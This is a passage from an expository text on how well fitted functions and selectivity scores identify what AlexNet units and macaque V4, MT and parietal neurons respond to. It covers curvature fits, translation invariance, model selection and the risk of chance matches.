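To fit the function to each unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each of the first four parameters, or 65,536 combinations. They kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses across the 362 images. This correlation, r, measures the quality of the fit and does not depend on k, which they set afterwards. For the V4 neurons, this search gave the same median correlation, 0.48, as the more elaborate fitting method of the original study.

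One of the best fits was to Conv2-113, unit 113 in the second layer, with r = 0.78. The published values differ slightly. The main text gives μc = 1.0, σc = 0.39, μa = 135° and σa = 23°, which describe a preference for a sharp point at the upper left. A figure caption gives σc as 0.53, and a table gives μc as 0.9, μa as 134°, σa as 22° and r as 0.76. The calculation below uses the values from the main text.

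Pasupathy and Connor list the curvatures of one of their shapes: 1.0 for each of two sharp points, −0.31 for a hollow and 0.2 for a broad curve. Suppose the points are at the top and on the right, with the hollow between them and the broad curve opposite the hollow.

| Boundary element | Curvature | Position | Curvature term | Position term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp point | 1.0 | 90° | 1.000 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
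| Sharp point | 1.0 | 0° | 1.000 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Hollow | −0.31 | 45° | 0.004 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Broad curve | 0.2 | 225° | 0.122 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

The upper point is 45° from the preferred position, so its position term is exp(−45² / (2 × 23²)), or 0.147. This point gives the largest product, so the predicted response is about 15% of k. If the shape turns 45° anticlockwise, the same point lands at 135° and the prediction rises to k. If the shape turns until the broad curve faces the upper left, the prediction is 12% of k. The other published values barely change the first two predictions, but they raise the third to 20% (using the table's values) or 32% (using the caption's). The preference for the upper left is therefore clear, but the unit's tolerance for blunter curves is less certain.

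The width of 23° was the narrowest that the search allowed, so the unit's real preference may be narrower, although rotations 45° apart could hardly show it. The stimuli also include no hollow with a curvature below −0.31, so no unit or neuron could show a preference for a sharp notch.

### Checking the fits

A flexible function can sometimes fit random numbers. To test for this, Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the 362 images and fitted the function again. The correlation was above 0.07 for 99% of the units before shuffling and for 1% after.

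The shuffled correlations are surprisingly low. With 362 images, even one fixed prediction would correlate with shuffled responses at more than 0.07 about 9% of the time, and choosing the best of 65,536 predictions should raise the chance level further, perhaps to around 0.2. Correlations of 0.7 are far above either level, so this matters only for weakly fitted units. Passing the shuffle test shows only that a unit responds to some property of the shapes that the function partly captures. That property need not be curvature, because shuffling would also destroy the fit for a unit that responds to the orientation of straight edges.

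The second check used an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. About 14% of its units had correlations above 0.5, so a correlation of 0.5 is not by itself a sign of learning. None reached the top of the range found in the trained network or in V4. Training made good fits much more common. In the trained network, the median correlation from Conv2 onwards was higher than the 0.48 of the V4 neurons.

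The third check was to correct the neurons' correlations for noise. Before correction, the V4 neurons had a lower median correlation than the layers from Conv2 to FC8. Afterwards, their median was higher than that of any layer. The best-fit neurons and units had similar correlations. The paper reports the best V4 neuron's correlation as 0.76 in one part and 0.80 in another, so it is unclear whether the best single fit was a neuron or a unit.

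### Moving the shapes

The function measures angular position from the centre of the shape, not the centre of the image, so a shape's curvatures and angular positions stay the same when it moves without turning. If a unit follows the function, its responses to the shapes should therefore keep the same rank order wherever the shapes appear in its receptive field, although all the responses may shrink towards the edge. This property, called *translation invariance*, provides a test of the function that the original fit did not.

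Pospisil and colleagues moved the whole set of shapes sideways in steps of two pixels and calculated a score for each unit:

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ).

Here pᵢ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i. Cov is the covariance, which is large and positive when the same shapes draw strong responses at both positions, and SD is the standard deviation of the responses. Both sums run over every pair of different positions. The score is 1 if the response profile changes only in size between positions, and 0 if the profiles at different positions are unrelated.

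With two positions, TI is the ordinary correlation. With more than two, it gives extra weight to positions where the unit responds strongly. For example, suppose the standard deviations at three positions are 10, 10 and 1, the first two profiles correlate at 0.9, and each correlates with the third at 0.1. The plain average of the correlations is 0.37, but TI is (90 + 1 + 1) / (100 + 10 + 10), or 0.77. A weak and unreliable response at the edge of the receptive field therefore lowers the score only a little.

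The comparison used a separate group of 39 V4 neurons, tested with up to 56 shapes at three to five positions. In one neuron, responses to centred shapes correlated at 0.97 with responses to the same shapes a sixth of a receptive field away. In AlexNet, TI rose steeply with depth, and only the last four layers, Conv5 to FC8, had medians close to or above the V4 median. Simulations of the noise in the recordings suggested that correcting for it would raise the neurons' scores only modestly.

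The architecture of a convolutional network does not produce this invariance on its own. Because the network repeats the same weights everywhere, another unit is guaranteed to respond when the shape moves, but the original unit may not keep preferring the same shapes. In the untrained network, the fully connected units rarely reached the median TI of the same layers after training.

The most V4-like unit overall was FC7-3591, with a fit of 0.77 and a TI of 0.91. Pospisil and colleagues compared it with a hypothetical best V4 neuron with scores of 0.80 and 0.97. Those two scores came from different sets of cells, so no recorded neuron had both. The unit is near the top of the V4 range on each measure separately, but the comparison does not show how often the two properties occur together in the brain.

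### A unit that fits well and still fails

Conv2-113 did not keep its shape preferences when the shapes moved. With the shapes 13 pixels to the left of centre, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but its profile there had almost no correlation with its profile at the centre. Its overall TI of 0.70 does not show this failure, because the score averages over many pairs of positions, including neighbouring ones where the profiles were similar.

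Pospisil and colleagues searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that most raised or lowered the activity of Conv2-113, then traced each response back through the network to find which parts of the patch had contributed. The unit responded most to lines at one orientation and was suppressed most by texture running roughly at right angles to them. The test shapes with a sharp point at the upper left also have long edges leading to it, and when such a shape was centered in the receptive field, those edges fell where the unit responds to lines. This would explain why a formula about points predicted the responses well, even though the unit responds just as readily to lines that aren't part of any object's outline.

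This is the same confusion as between ripeness and colour in the apple example, and it occurs in one of the best-fitted units in the network. The other well-fitted units in Conv2 also responded to orientations and textures. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2017) had suggested in an earlier conference abstract, *Evaluating and Interpreting a Convolutional Neural Net as a Model of V4*, that even second-layer units could be good models of V4. The photographs are a strong reason to doubt that these units represent the outlines of objects.

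In the middle layers, the best-fitted units more often responded to parts of outlines. Four of them show how far the formula and the photographs agree:

| Unit | r | TI | Curvature (μc, σc) | Position (μa, σa) | Photographs that raised activity most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv3-020 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.5, 0.01 | 224°, 171° | Upper borders of bright forms, such as flames |
| Conv3-156 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.5, 0.01 | 337°, 171° | Lower borders of light objects, such as dogs' paws |
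| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.9, 0.29 | 89°, 30° | Upward points, such as wolf ears and steeples |
| Conv5-161 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.2, 0.16 | 112°, 87° | Rounded tops of white dogs' heads |

For the two Conv5 units, the formula and the photographs support the same description. Conv5-144, for example, has a fitted preference for a sharp point at the top, which matches the wolf ears and steeples in its photographs. The two Conv3 units are less convincing. Their photographs show borders on a definite side of an object, but their fitted functions hardly depend on position. With a σa of 171°, the broadest the search allowed, the position term falls only to about 0.57 on the opposite side of the shape. The weak preference of Conv3-020 even points to the lower left, although its photographs show upper borders. A unit can therefore have a correlation near 0.7 and a sensible set of photographs even when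 its fitted parameters don't describe what the photographs show. Anyone who wants to interpret a unit by its formula needs to check each parameter against the photographs.

For the fully connected layers, the problem is instead that the formula describes how units respond to plain white silhouettes, which is a small part of their behaviour. In FC6 and FC7, the best photograph drove the ten most V4-like units four to five times as strongly, on average, as the best shape, and in FC8 more than eight times as strongly. FC8 has one unit for each category, and its ten best-fitted units included those for red wolves, ping-pong balls and bathing caps. Such a unit may well be sensitive to pointed or rounded tops, but colour, texture and background probably contribute to its response too.

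### Predicting the neurons directly

All these comparisons rely on fitting the formula to both the unit and the neuron. Pospisil and colleagues also tested whether a unit could predict a neuron without the formula. For each of the 109 V4 neurons, they searched for the best of the 22,096 units and, separately, for the best version of the formula. They ran both searches on a random four-fifths of the neuron's data and tested the selected unit and formula on the remaining fifth, then repeated this 50 times and averaged the results. Without held-out data, the larger search could have done better simply by having more chances to fit noise.

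The formula did better for 56 neurons and a single unit did better for 53. Only 21 of these differences were significant, 11 favouring the formula and 10 favouring a unit. Overall, the five-parameter formula predicted the neurons about as well as the best unit in a network with about 61 million weights. However, someone must work out the curvature and position of each boundary element before using the formula, whereas the network starts from the pixels.

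Two models can fit a neuron equally well while capturing different parts of its behaviour. To check for this, Pospisil and colleagues removed everything the formula explained from each neuron's responses and compared the remainder with the network. The median correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.47 between the formula and the original responses. For 94 of the 109 neurons, the formula explained more variance than the units explained on their own. In most cases, then, the units and the formula seem to capture much the same thing. But the remainder also contains noise, so even with a correlation of only 0.29, the formula may miss some real structure. The natural place to look for it would be the ten neurons for which a unit was clearly better.

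The formula describes some units well, mostly in the middle layers. In their published reply to the journal's reviewers, Pospisil and colleagues wrote that only a minority of units match once the tests with moved shapes and photographs are taken into account. The evidence for correspondence with V4 is also limited. Single units predict the responses of single neurons to held-out images, without a weighted sum of many units. But the test images were silhouettes from the same set, often rotations of shapes used in the fitting, and physiologists had chosen the neurons for their sensitivity to shape.

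The reviewers thought the result was almost inevitable, since the brain and AlexNet both process natural images through a series of stages. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the monkeys had grown up in an animal colony and had never seen the photographs used to train AlexNet, and that AlexNet has no feedback and no separate inhibitory cells. These differences make the match more interesting, but they do not remove the objection. Outlines matter for most visual tasks, so many networks may develop some sensitivity to them. The untrained network shows that training is needed, but only networks trained on other tasks could show whether it has to be training to recognise objects.

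The study did not test whether AlexNet uses boundary curvature. Pospisil and colleagues suggested that Conv5-144 may help the network distinguish dog breeds with pointed ears from those without. This is a plausible guess about an intermediate variable, but they did not silence the unit, which would have tested it directly.

### What later work on V4 has added

The silhouettes contained no texture or variation in colour, so they could not show whether V4 neurons also respond to these properties. Pospisil and colleagues raised this possibility, and later experiments support it. Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, recorded responses to texture images in V1, V2 and V4. They could decode the structure of the images best from V4, where individual recording sites differed most in the textures they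 preferred. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used neurons' responses to guide the synthesis of images towards what each neuron preferred. V4 neurons aligned more strongly with an image generator that emphasised texture than with one that emphasised object structure. These results suggest that the curvature formula describes only part of what V4 neurons respond to, although they do not show that it is wrong for silhouettes. This weakens any inference from a good fit to the meaning of a neuron or unit.

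The formula also cannot describe which features suppress a neuron. It predicts zero, its minimum, for any shape that lacks the preferred element, whatever else the shape contains. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that, for many V4 neurons, the most suppressive images have a coherent structure, such as another arrangement of contours or a contrasting texture. Similarly, lines at right angles to Conv2-113's preferred orientation suppressed it. A function with one preferred feature and one suppressive feature might fit such neurons and units better.

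Su and El-Shamayleh (2026), in *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations*, applied a version of the formula to V4 neurons of known type. They made either excitatory or inhibitory neurons sensitive to light, so they could use a flash to tell which type they were recording. Among the cells that responded to visual stimuli, 37% of the excitatory neurons but only 6% of the inhibitory ones (a single cell) reached a correlation of 0.7. AlexNet's units do not divide into these two types, so a unit that matches "V4 neurons" probably matches the excitatory ones.

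Their results also show why fits should be tested on held-out data. For the excitatory neurons, the median correlation fell from 0.66 on the images used for fitting to 0.48 on held-out images. For the inhibitory neurons, it fell from 0.52 to 0.16, so the higher value came largely from overfitting. Su and El-Shamayleh used only 104 images, and their version of the formula was more flexible because it also included the curvatures on either side of the preferred element. The AlexNet study used a simpler formula and more images, so its fits should have overfitted much less. The function's median correlation with the V4 neurons was indeed almost the same in the original fits (0.48) and in the later comparison with single units (0.47).

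V4 neurons also differ from AlexNet units in timing. Selectivity for bar orientation emerged in V4 neurons after a median of 60 milliseconds, whereas selectivity for contour shape took 110. Su and El-Shamayleh suggest that excitatory neurons compute contour shape gradually, possibly with help from feedback or connections within V4. AlexNet passes each image through its layers once, so its units cannot develop a preference over time. An AlexNet unit may have the same final response profile as a V4 neuron but compute it differently.

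## Choosing the candidate function

A fitted function can describe a unit only in terms of the variables the investigator includes. The curvature function has no term for oriented lines, so fitting it to Conv2-113, a unit that responds to lines, made the unit look like a detector of sharp points.

### How a good fit can name the wrong feature

Suppose that the stimuli differ in two features, the sharpness of a corner and the length of the edges beside it, and that these correlate at 0.9. A unit follows only edge length, at r = 0.8, and the rest of its variation has nothing to do with either feature. A function of corner sharpness then correlates with the unit at

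0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

An investigator who tested only corner sharpness would explain 52% of the unit's variance and have no reason to suspect it was the wrong feature. Held-out stimuli from the same set would not help, because the two features correlate there too. Only stimuli in which the features vary independently would reveal the mistake. On those, edge length would still score about 0.8, while corner sharpness would fall to about zero, usually within 0.12 of it with 300 stimuli.

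Fitting both features to the original stimuli is a weaker test. If the investigator measures edge length exactly, corner sharpness adds nothing to the prediction. But if the formula for edge length is slightly wrong and correlates at only 0.9 with what the unit responds to, its score drops to 0.72, the same as the score for corner sharpness, which is the wrong feature. A slightly worse formula would score below it. Comparing candidate functions therefore tests how accurate each formula is as well as which variable matters.

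### Planes or basis functions

Two functions can also fit the same neurons about equally well but give them different roles. Zipser and Andersen described many gain fields in area 7a as planar. For a stimulus at retinal position r and an eye position e, both measured along one dimension, a neuron with a planar gain field has the firing rate

A = exp(−(r − rᵢ)² / 2σ²) × (αe + γ),

where rᵢ is the preferred retinal position, σ is the width of the receptive field, and α and γ set the slope and height of the gain. Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, proposed an S-shaped gain instead:

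A = exp(−(r − rᵢ)² / 2σ²) / (1 + exp(−(e − eᵢ) / T)).

Here eᵢ is the eye position at which the gain reaches half its maximum, and T sets how gradually it rises. The planar gain keeps rising as the eyes turn, whereas the S-shaped gain levels off at both ends.

The small difference between planar and S-shaped gains affects what later neurons can compute. *Basis functions* are a set of functions whose weighted sums can approximate almost any other function of the same inputs. Neurons with planar gain do not form such a set. For a stimulus at a fixed place on the retina, each neuron's response is a straight line in eye position e, so any weighted sum of the responses is also a straight line. But for the same stimulus, the response of a neuron with a head-centred receptive field must rise and then fall as the eyes turn. S-shaped gains can produce this, because subtracting one S-curve from another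 that begins to rise earlier leaves a hump.

Pouget and Sejnowski simulated 121 neurons with S-shaped gains. Summing the neurons' responses with one set of weights produced a head-centred receptive field, and another set produced one fixed on the retina. The average error was within 3%. On this account, area 7a combines retinal and eye position in a form from which other areas can calculate whatever they need, such as the direction of an eye movement or a reach, rather than calculating head-centred position in particular.

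The two formulas make different predictions about whether the gain levels off within the range of eye movement, roughly 50° to either side. The original recordings could hardly show this, because they covered only nine gaze directions on a grid with 20° spacing. The table compares an S-curve that has eᵢ = 0° and T = 8° with a straight line:

| Eye position | S-shaped gain | Straight-line gain |
|---|---|---|
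| −40° | 0.01 | −0.35 |
| −20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 40° | 0.99 | 1.35 |

At the three positions in the experimental range, the S-curve and the line are identical. An S-curve centred elsewhere would not match a line exactly, but a regression would still usually find a planar component. In an earlier paper, *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, Pouget and Sejnowski argued that the recordings showed only that gain rises steadily in one direction.

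Pouget and Sejnowski looked for levelling off by fitting planes to the gain fields of 174 neurons from area 7a and calculating how far the eyes would have to turn before each plane reached zero. A firing rate can't be negative, so a neuron whose plane reaches zero within the eyes' range must level off there. Many planes reached zero within 40°. Others formed two large groups beyond 80°, and these neurons could be truly planar or already close to their maximum rate. The evidence is indirect because it depends on extending each plane beyond the positions tested, and it doesn't show whether neurons level off at the upper end of the curve. However, the simulation worked equally well with gains that were flat at zero and then rose in a straight line, so levelling off at the bottom is enough for the basis-function account.

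Later work has not settled the shape of gain fields. *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space* notes that nobody has measured them at enough gaze directions to establish their shape, and that a plane fitted only 39% of them well in one of the original studies. In the paper's simulations, populations with planar, S-shaped, peaked and mixed gain fields all carried enough information to recover eye position, so success at that task can't identify the right function.

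The 1988 network does not support choosing a plane either, because its hidden units apply an S-shaped curve to their inputs, so their outputs must eventually level off. For a hidden unit, at least, the shape of the gain function is easy to determine, because an investigator can set the eye-position inputs to any value and measure the gain directly.

### When every function fits

The problem can be much worse with noisy neurons. *Model-Free Estimation of Tuning Curves and Their Attentional Modulation* (Helmer, Kozyrev and colleagues, 2016) analysed recordings from the motion area MT in four monkeys. The monkeys saw two patterns of moving dots whose directions differed by 120°. The pair appeared at 12 rotations, 30° apart, so a neuron's tuning curve should have two peaks, one for each pattern moving in the neuron's preferred direction. The monkeys attended either to a point outside the neuron's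 receptive field or to one of the patterns. The patterns were side by side for 109 neurons and overlapped for another 146.

Helmer and colleagues fitted eight functions to each tuning curve. Five were bell-shaped, including the Gaussian, and three were Fourier series (sums of sine and cosine waves) of different lengths. Nearly every function fitted nearly every neuron by a standard test of fit. The same was true of simulated neurons with a known tuning function and realistic noise, so a good fit was not enough to identify the true function even when one existed.

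They then compared the functions with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises parameters:

AIC = K log(S / K) + 2M.

K is the number of stimuli, S is the sum of squared errors and M is the number of free parameters. The function with the lowest AIC is chosen. For small samples, statisticians often recommend a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2M(M + 1) / (K − M − 1). With 12 stimuli, this correction raises the penalty for a nine-parameter Fourier series from 18 to 108, and the penalty for a five-parameter series from 10 to 20. For the nine-parameter series to score lower than the five-parameter one, its squared error must be about half as large under AIC, but about 1,500 times smaller under AICc.

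Under AIC, the nine-parameter Fourier series was best most often, but under AICc, the five-parameter series was clearly best for pairs of patterns. The Gaussian, which physiologists use most, was best for only 6–15% of neurons under AIC. Noise alone probably does not explain the Gaussian's poor result, because when Helmer and colleagues simulated neurons with Gaussian tuning, a Fourier series with the same number of parameters no longer beat the Gaussian.

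The choice of function also affected the conclusions. In one neuron that all eight functions seemed to fit reasonably well, the estimated position of one peak varied by up to 64° depending on the function. Across the population, the functions usually agreed on whether two conditions differed, but in many comparisons, including some on the effects of attention, they did not.

Helmer and colleagues instead apply simple rules to the 12 average responses, without fitting a function. For example, the preferred direction is the one with the highest average response, and the height of a peak is its distance above the lowest response. The results mostly agreed with the fits. When the patterns were side by side, attention raised the median height of the attended peak from 0.68 to 0.76 of the neuron's maximum response to a single pattern, and lowered the other peak from 0.60 to 0.50. When the patterns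 overlapped, both peaks rose. Using the rules, they also found that attention made the tuning curves lopsided when the patterns were side by side, which is hard to detect by fitting a symmetrical bell curve.

This method can locate a peak only to the nearest 30°, and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. With a long list of rules, some comparisons will also look significant by chance. The first two problems largely disappear for hidden units, which have no noise in most networks and can be tested at any number of directions. But the method still describes a response along a variable that somebody chose, so if direction was the wrong variable, the method can't show it.

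Small differences between functions can matter. *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery* describes an AI search for a better formula for tuning curves in the visual cortex. The main change, according to The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI*, was to replace the exponent 2 in the Gaussian with a free parameter. The conference abstract *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes* reports that the best value was usually near 1, which gives the curve a pointed peak. The new formula fitted single cells only modestly better. But smooth tuning curves imply that a population's activity varies in only a few independent ways, whereas recordings show many, and the pointed curves reproduced the recordings almost perfectly.

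### Selectivity scores

Researchers often summarise a unit's preference with a single score instead of a function, and their choice of score can affect what they conclude. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues re-tested units in AlexNet that seemed to detect particular objects. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. By this standard, unit FC6-1199 detects monarch butterflies, which appeared in 59 of its top 60 images.

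However, the test set contained 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 are a hit rate of only 5%. Another 72 monarchs produced no activity. Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in other images. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, about 99% of the images that activated the unit were not monarchs. Gale and colleagues call this share a false-alarm rate, but the term usually means the share of all non-monarchs that pass the threshold, which their other figures imply was no more than about 12%. Monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the 721,536 images, so even a moderate false-alarm rate in the usual sense lets in far more other images than monarchs.

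The unit clearly responds more to monarchs than to most things, perhaps because of a feature that monarchs often have, but it is a poor detector of them. Gale and colleagues found no hidden unit in AlexNet that fully separated one category from the rest. In the best case, 8% of a category's images activated the unit more strongly than every image from other categories.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why a unit's top images are misleading. In their example, a unit responds to two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Four possible labels for the unit get these scores:

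| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score, which the 60-image rule is based on, can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Overlap, the number of images that meet both conditions divided by the number that meet either, identifies the right label.

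Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by randomly removing half the correct labels or adding an equal number of wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five reliably did: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve (which combines them over all thresholds). Most of the others failed on units that rarely respond, because the many images that neither fit the label nor activate the unit dominate the score. Correlation also did best on units whose function was already known, but it failed when half the test images came from those that activated the unit most, which is a common shortcut.

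### Finding candidates nobody thought of

Comparing functions on held-out stimuli can only choose among candidates already proposed. One way to find new ones is to synthesise the image that excites a unit most. A program starts from any image and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the unit's activity. Adjusting individual pixels tends to produce noise-like images, so researchers often adjust the input to an image-generating network instead, which keeps the result realistic.

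These images are less informative than they look. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of synthesised images and asked whether each panel had an object or place in common. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for 59% of AlexNet's output units, but for only 4% of units in Conv5 and 3% in FC6. Even for those few hidden units, the object people named usually differed from the category of the photograph that excited the unit most. A synthesised image also shows only what activates a unit most strongly, not what else activates it.

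Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, looked for the variables that account for most of the activity in a whole layer. They recorded the layer's responses to a million photographs, used a statistical method to find the main directions in which activity varied, and synthesised a row of images along each direction. To test the approach, they built an artificial layer of 28 edge filters that differed in three known ways. Independent component analysis recovered all three, principal component analysis recovered two, and two other methods recovered none. A person still has to judge what changes along each row, and Dey and colleagues warn that people tend to notice the changes they expect.

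Language models can now write the candidate descriptions. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, did this for 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 of macaque monkeys. They used a digital twin, a network trained to predict each neuron's responses, to find the 15 photographs out of 1.2 million that should excite the neuron most and the 15 that should excite it least. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned each photograph in detail, then summarised what the captions in each set had in common. One V4 neuron, for example, seemed to prefer glossy, round, eye-like forms. The V1 descriptions mentioned edges, fine or coarse patterns and contrast, as decades of physiology would suggest.

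To test a description, Lad and colleagues had an image generator draw new pictures from it. They rotated, resized and shifted each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response, and did the same with random photographs as a null comparison. The table shows how often the best picture beat 95% of natural photographs, in the direction of either excitation or suppression:

| Area and type of description | Neurons | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
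|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap from random photographs is large, so the descriptions clearly contain information about what the neurons prefer. But every response came from the digital twin, and no monkey saw the new pictures. Lad and colleagues also excluded the 48% of recorded V4 neurons that the twin did not predict well. A stricter null comparison would swap descriptions between neurons to check whether each description works best for its own neuron.

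The test also can't detect a description that is too narrow. The description "a glossy eye" would pass for a neuron that responds to any dark disc, because pictures of glossy eyes would excite that neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests that rely on generated images share this bias. Scoring ordinary photographs by how well they match the description, then correlating those scores with the neuron's responses, would reveal that the description is too narrow.

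### A rule for choosing

An investigator should include a rival function for every stimulus feature that correlates with the proposed variable across the stimulus set. In vision, these features usually include brightness, size, contrast and edge orientation. The investigator should also include at least two functions of the proposed variable, with different shapes. A very flexible model, such as a small network, helps to show how much of the unit's response is predictable at all. The test set should contain stimuli for which the candidates predict different responses, such as eye positions of 40° in the gain-field example.

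For hidden units, scoring candidate functions on held-out stimuli is the best way to penalize flexibility, because new stimuli are very easy to test and parameters that fit only quirks of the original set do not improve the score. This also works for verbal descriptions, which have no parameters to count. For a neuron with a dozen stimuli, the investigator can calculate both AIC and AICc. If they favor different functions, there are probably too few stimuli to decide. When functions tie, Helmer and colleagues advise distrusting any conclusion that holds under only a few of them. If the tied functions involve different variables, the meaning of the unit remains open.

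The investigator should also decide before fitting what counts as failure. A reasonable minimum is that the best simple function explains half the variance that the flexible model can predict on held-out stimuli, and still does so when correlated features are varied independently. If only the flexible model predicts well, the unit's responses follow a pattern that none of the simple functions describes. If the flexible model also predicts poorly, the stimuli may lack whatever drives the unit, and new stimuli are likely to help more than new functions. In both cases, the investigator should report that no candidate fits and publish the response profile so that others can test their own candidates.

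## Telling real matches from chance and overfitting

An investigator who tests thousands of units will find some that resemble a neuron, or seem to fit a candidate function, by chance. These matches can look real because the function is flexible enough to fit the noise in a single response profile, because the search covers so many units that a good match was bound to turn up, or because the test data are more similar to the training data than the investigator realises. Held-out data help in all three cases, but only if the investigator chooses correctly what to hold out.

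### A function that follows noise

Fitting a constant and p adjustable weights to n random numbers explains, on average, p / (n − 1) of their variance. Helmer and colleagues fitted a nine-parameter Fourier series, made up of a constant and eight weights, to 12 average responses. If those responses were pure noise, the series would still explain 8/11, or 73%, of their variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. With 362 stimuli, it would explain about 2%. The rule applies to weights in a sum. Parameters that change a function's shape, such as the preferred curvature in the V4 formula, can add more flexibility than the same number of weights.

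The remedy is again to score the fitted function on new stimuli. This test is necessary even for noise-free hidden units, because a flexible function can by chance fit the effects of features it leaves out.

### The best of many units

A comparison with no adjustable parameters can still mislead if the investigator repeats it often enough. Suppose someone correlates a neuron's response profile with the profiles of 1,000 unrelated units. Each correlation r differs from zero only by chance. The Fisher transformation,

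z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

converts r into a quantity that is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n stimuli. With 50 stimuli, this is 1/√47, or 0.146. The highest of 1,000 independent values from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best unit should reach

z = 3.24 × 0.146 = 0.473,

which converts back to r = 0.44. With 362 stimuli, the standard deviation is 0.053, the best z is 0.171 and the best r is about 0.17.

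| Unrelated units searched | Best r over 50 stimuli | Best r over 362 stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 22,096 (as in the AlexNet study) | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Units in a real network often resemble one another, so searching 22,096 units is like searching a smaller number of independent ones, and the chance level is somewhat lower than the value in the table.

An ordinary significance test doesn't account for the search for the best unit. A single unrelated unit chosen in advance would reach a correlation of 0.44 over 50 stimuli by chance only about seven times in 10,000, so the best of 1,000 unrelated units looks highly significant. The search may also miss a real match. If one of the 1,000 units has a true correlation of 0.3 with the neuron, it will score highest only about 14% of the time with 50 stimuli, but about 99% of the time with 362.

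The investigator should therefore choose the unit on one set of stimuli and score it on another. With 50 new stimuli, an unrelated unit's correlation will fall to about zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. When there are too few stimuli to divide, the investigator can shuffle the neuron's responses across stimuli many times, repeat the whole search each time, and compare the best real score with the best score from each shuffle. Testing only the winning unit against the shuffled responses isn't enough, because it leaves out the search that made the score high.

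### Units that seem to count

Some neurons in monkeys and crows fire most when the animal sees a particular number of items, even if it has not been trained to judge number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for similar units in a network they had trained only to classify photographs. They showed it three sets of dot images, each covering the same 16 numbers between 1 and 30. In the standard set, the dots were all about the same size. One control set kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and the other used items of various shapes within an outline of constant size. They used seven images for each combination of number and set, or 336 in all, to match the monkey experiments.

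Nasr and colleagues tested each unit with a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which separated the effects of number and image set on the unit's response. They called a unit number-selective if number had a significant effect (P < 0.01), image set did not, and the effect of number did not differ significantly between sets (no significant interaction). Of the 37,632 units in the layer they tested, 3,601 (9.6%) passed, compared with about 10% of neurons in animals without number training. The units' tuning curves also resembled those of neurons, peaking at a preferred number and broadening for larger numbers.

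*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) repeated the test with 5 to 100 images per combination. The share of selective units fell to about 2% with 20 images and to zero with 80. With the original seven images, 12.8% of the units in an untrained network passed, more than in the trained one, and their tuning curves also looked much like those of monkey neurons. Zhang and Wu concluded that the original result was an artefact of using so few images to test so many units.

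The artefact is real, but false positives cannot explain most of it. If number affected none of the 37,632 units, a threshold of 0.01 would still pass about 376, and the other requirements would remove a few of those. The observed count, 3,601, is almost ten times as high. Many units have skewed responses that violate the assumptions of ANOVA, which could raise the rate of false positives, but a tenfold increase would be surprising. The large number of units tested does not explain the excess either, because it raises the number of false positives but not their share of the units. A NeurIPS reviewer of *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) wrote that about 1% of the selective units were probably false positives, but that rate applies to all units without a number effect, so false positives could make up as much as a tenth of the 3,601 selective units.

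The falling count suggests that units were failing the requirement that the image set have no significant effect, the only requirement that becomes harder to meet with more data. If the selective units were false positives, their share would stay near 1% with any number of images. If they responded to number alone, nearly all would continue to pass, because more data make a real effect easier to detect. When the count reached zero, below the level expected from chance, nearly every unit must have shown a detectable effect of the image set or an interaction.

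A unit can pass the test simply because there is too little data. Suppose a unit's average responses to the three sets are evenly spaced, and the highest and lowest differ by 0.2 standard deviations of its responses within a combination. The test would detect this difference about 9% of the time with seven images per combination, about 37% with 20, and about 98% with 80. Most such units would therefore pass the original test as unaffected by the image set.

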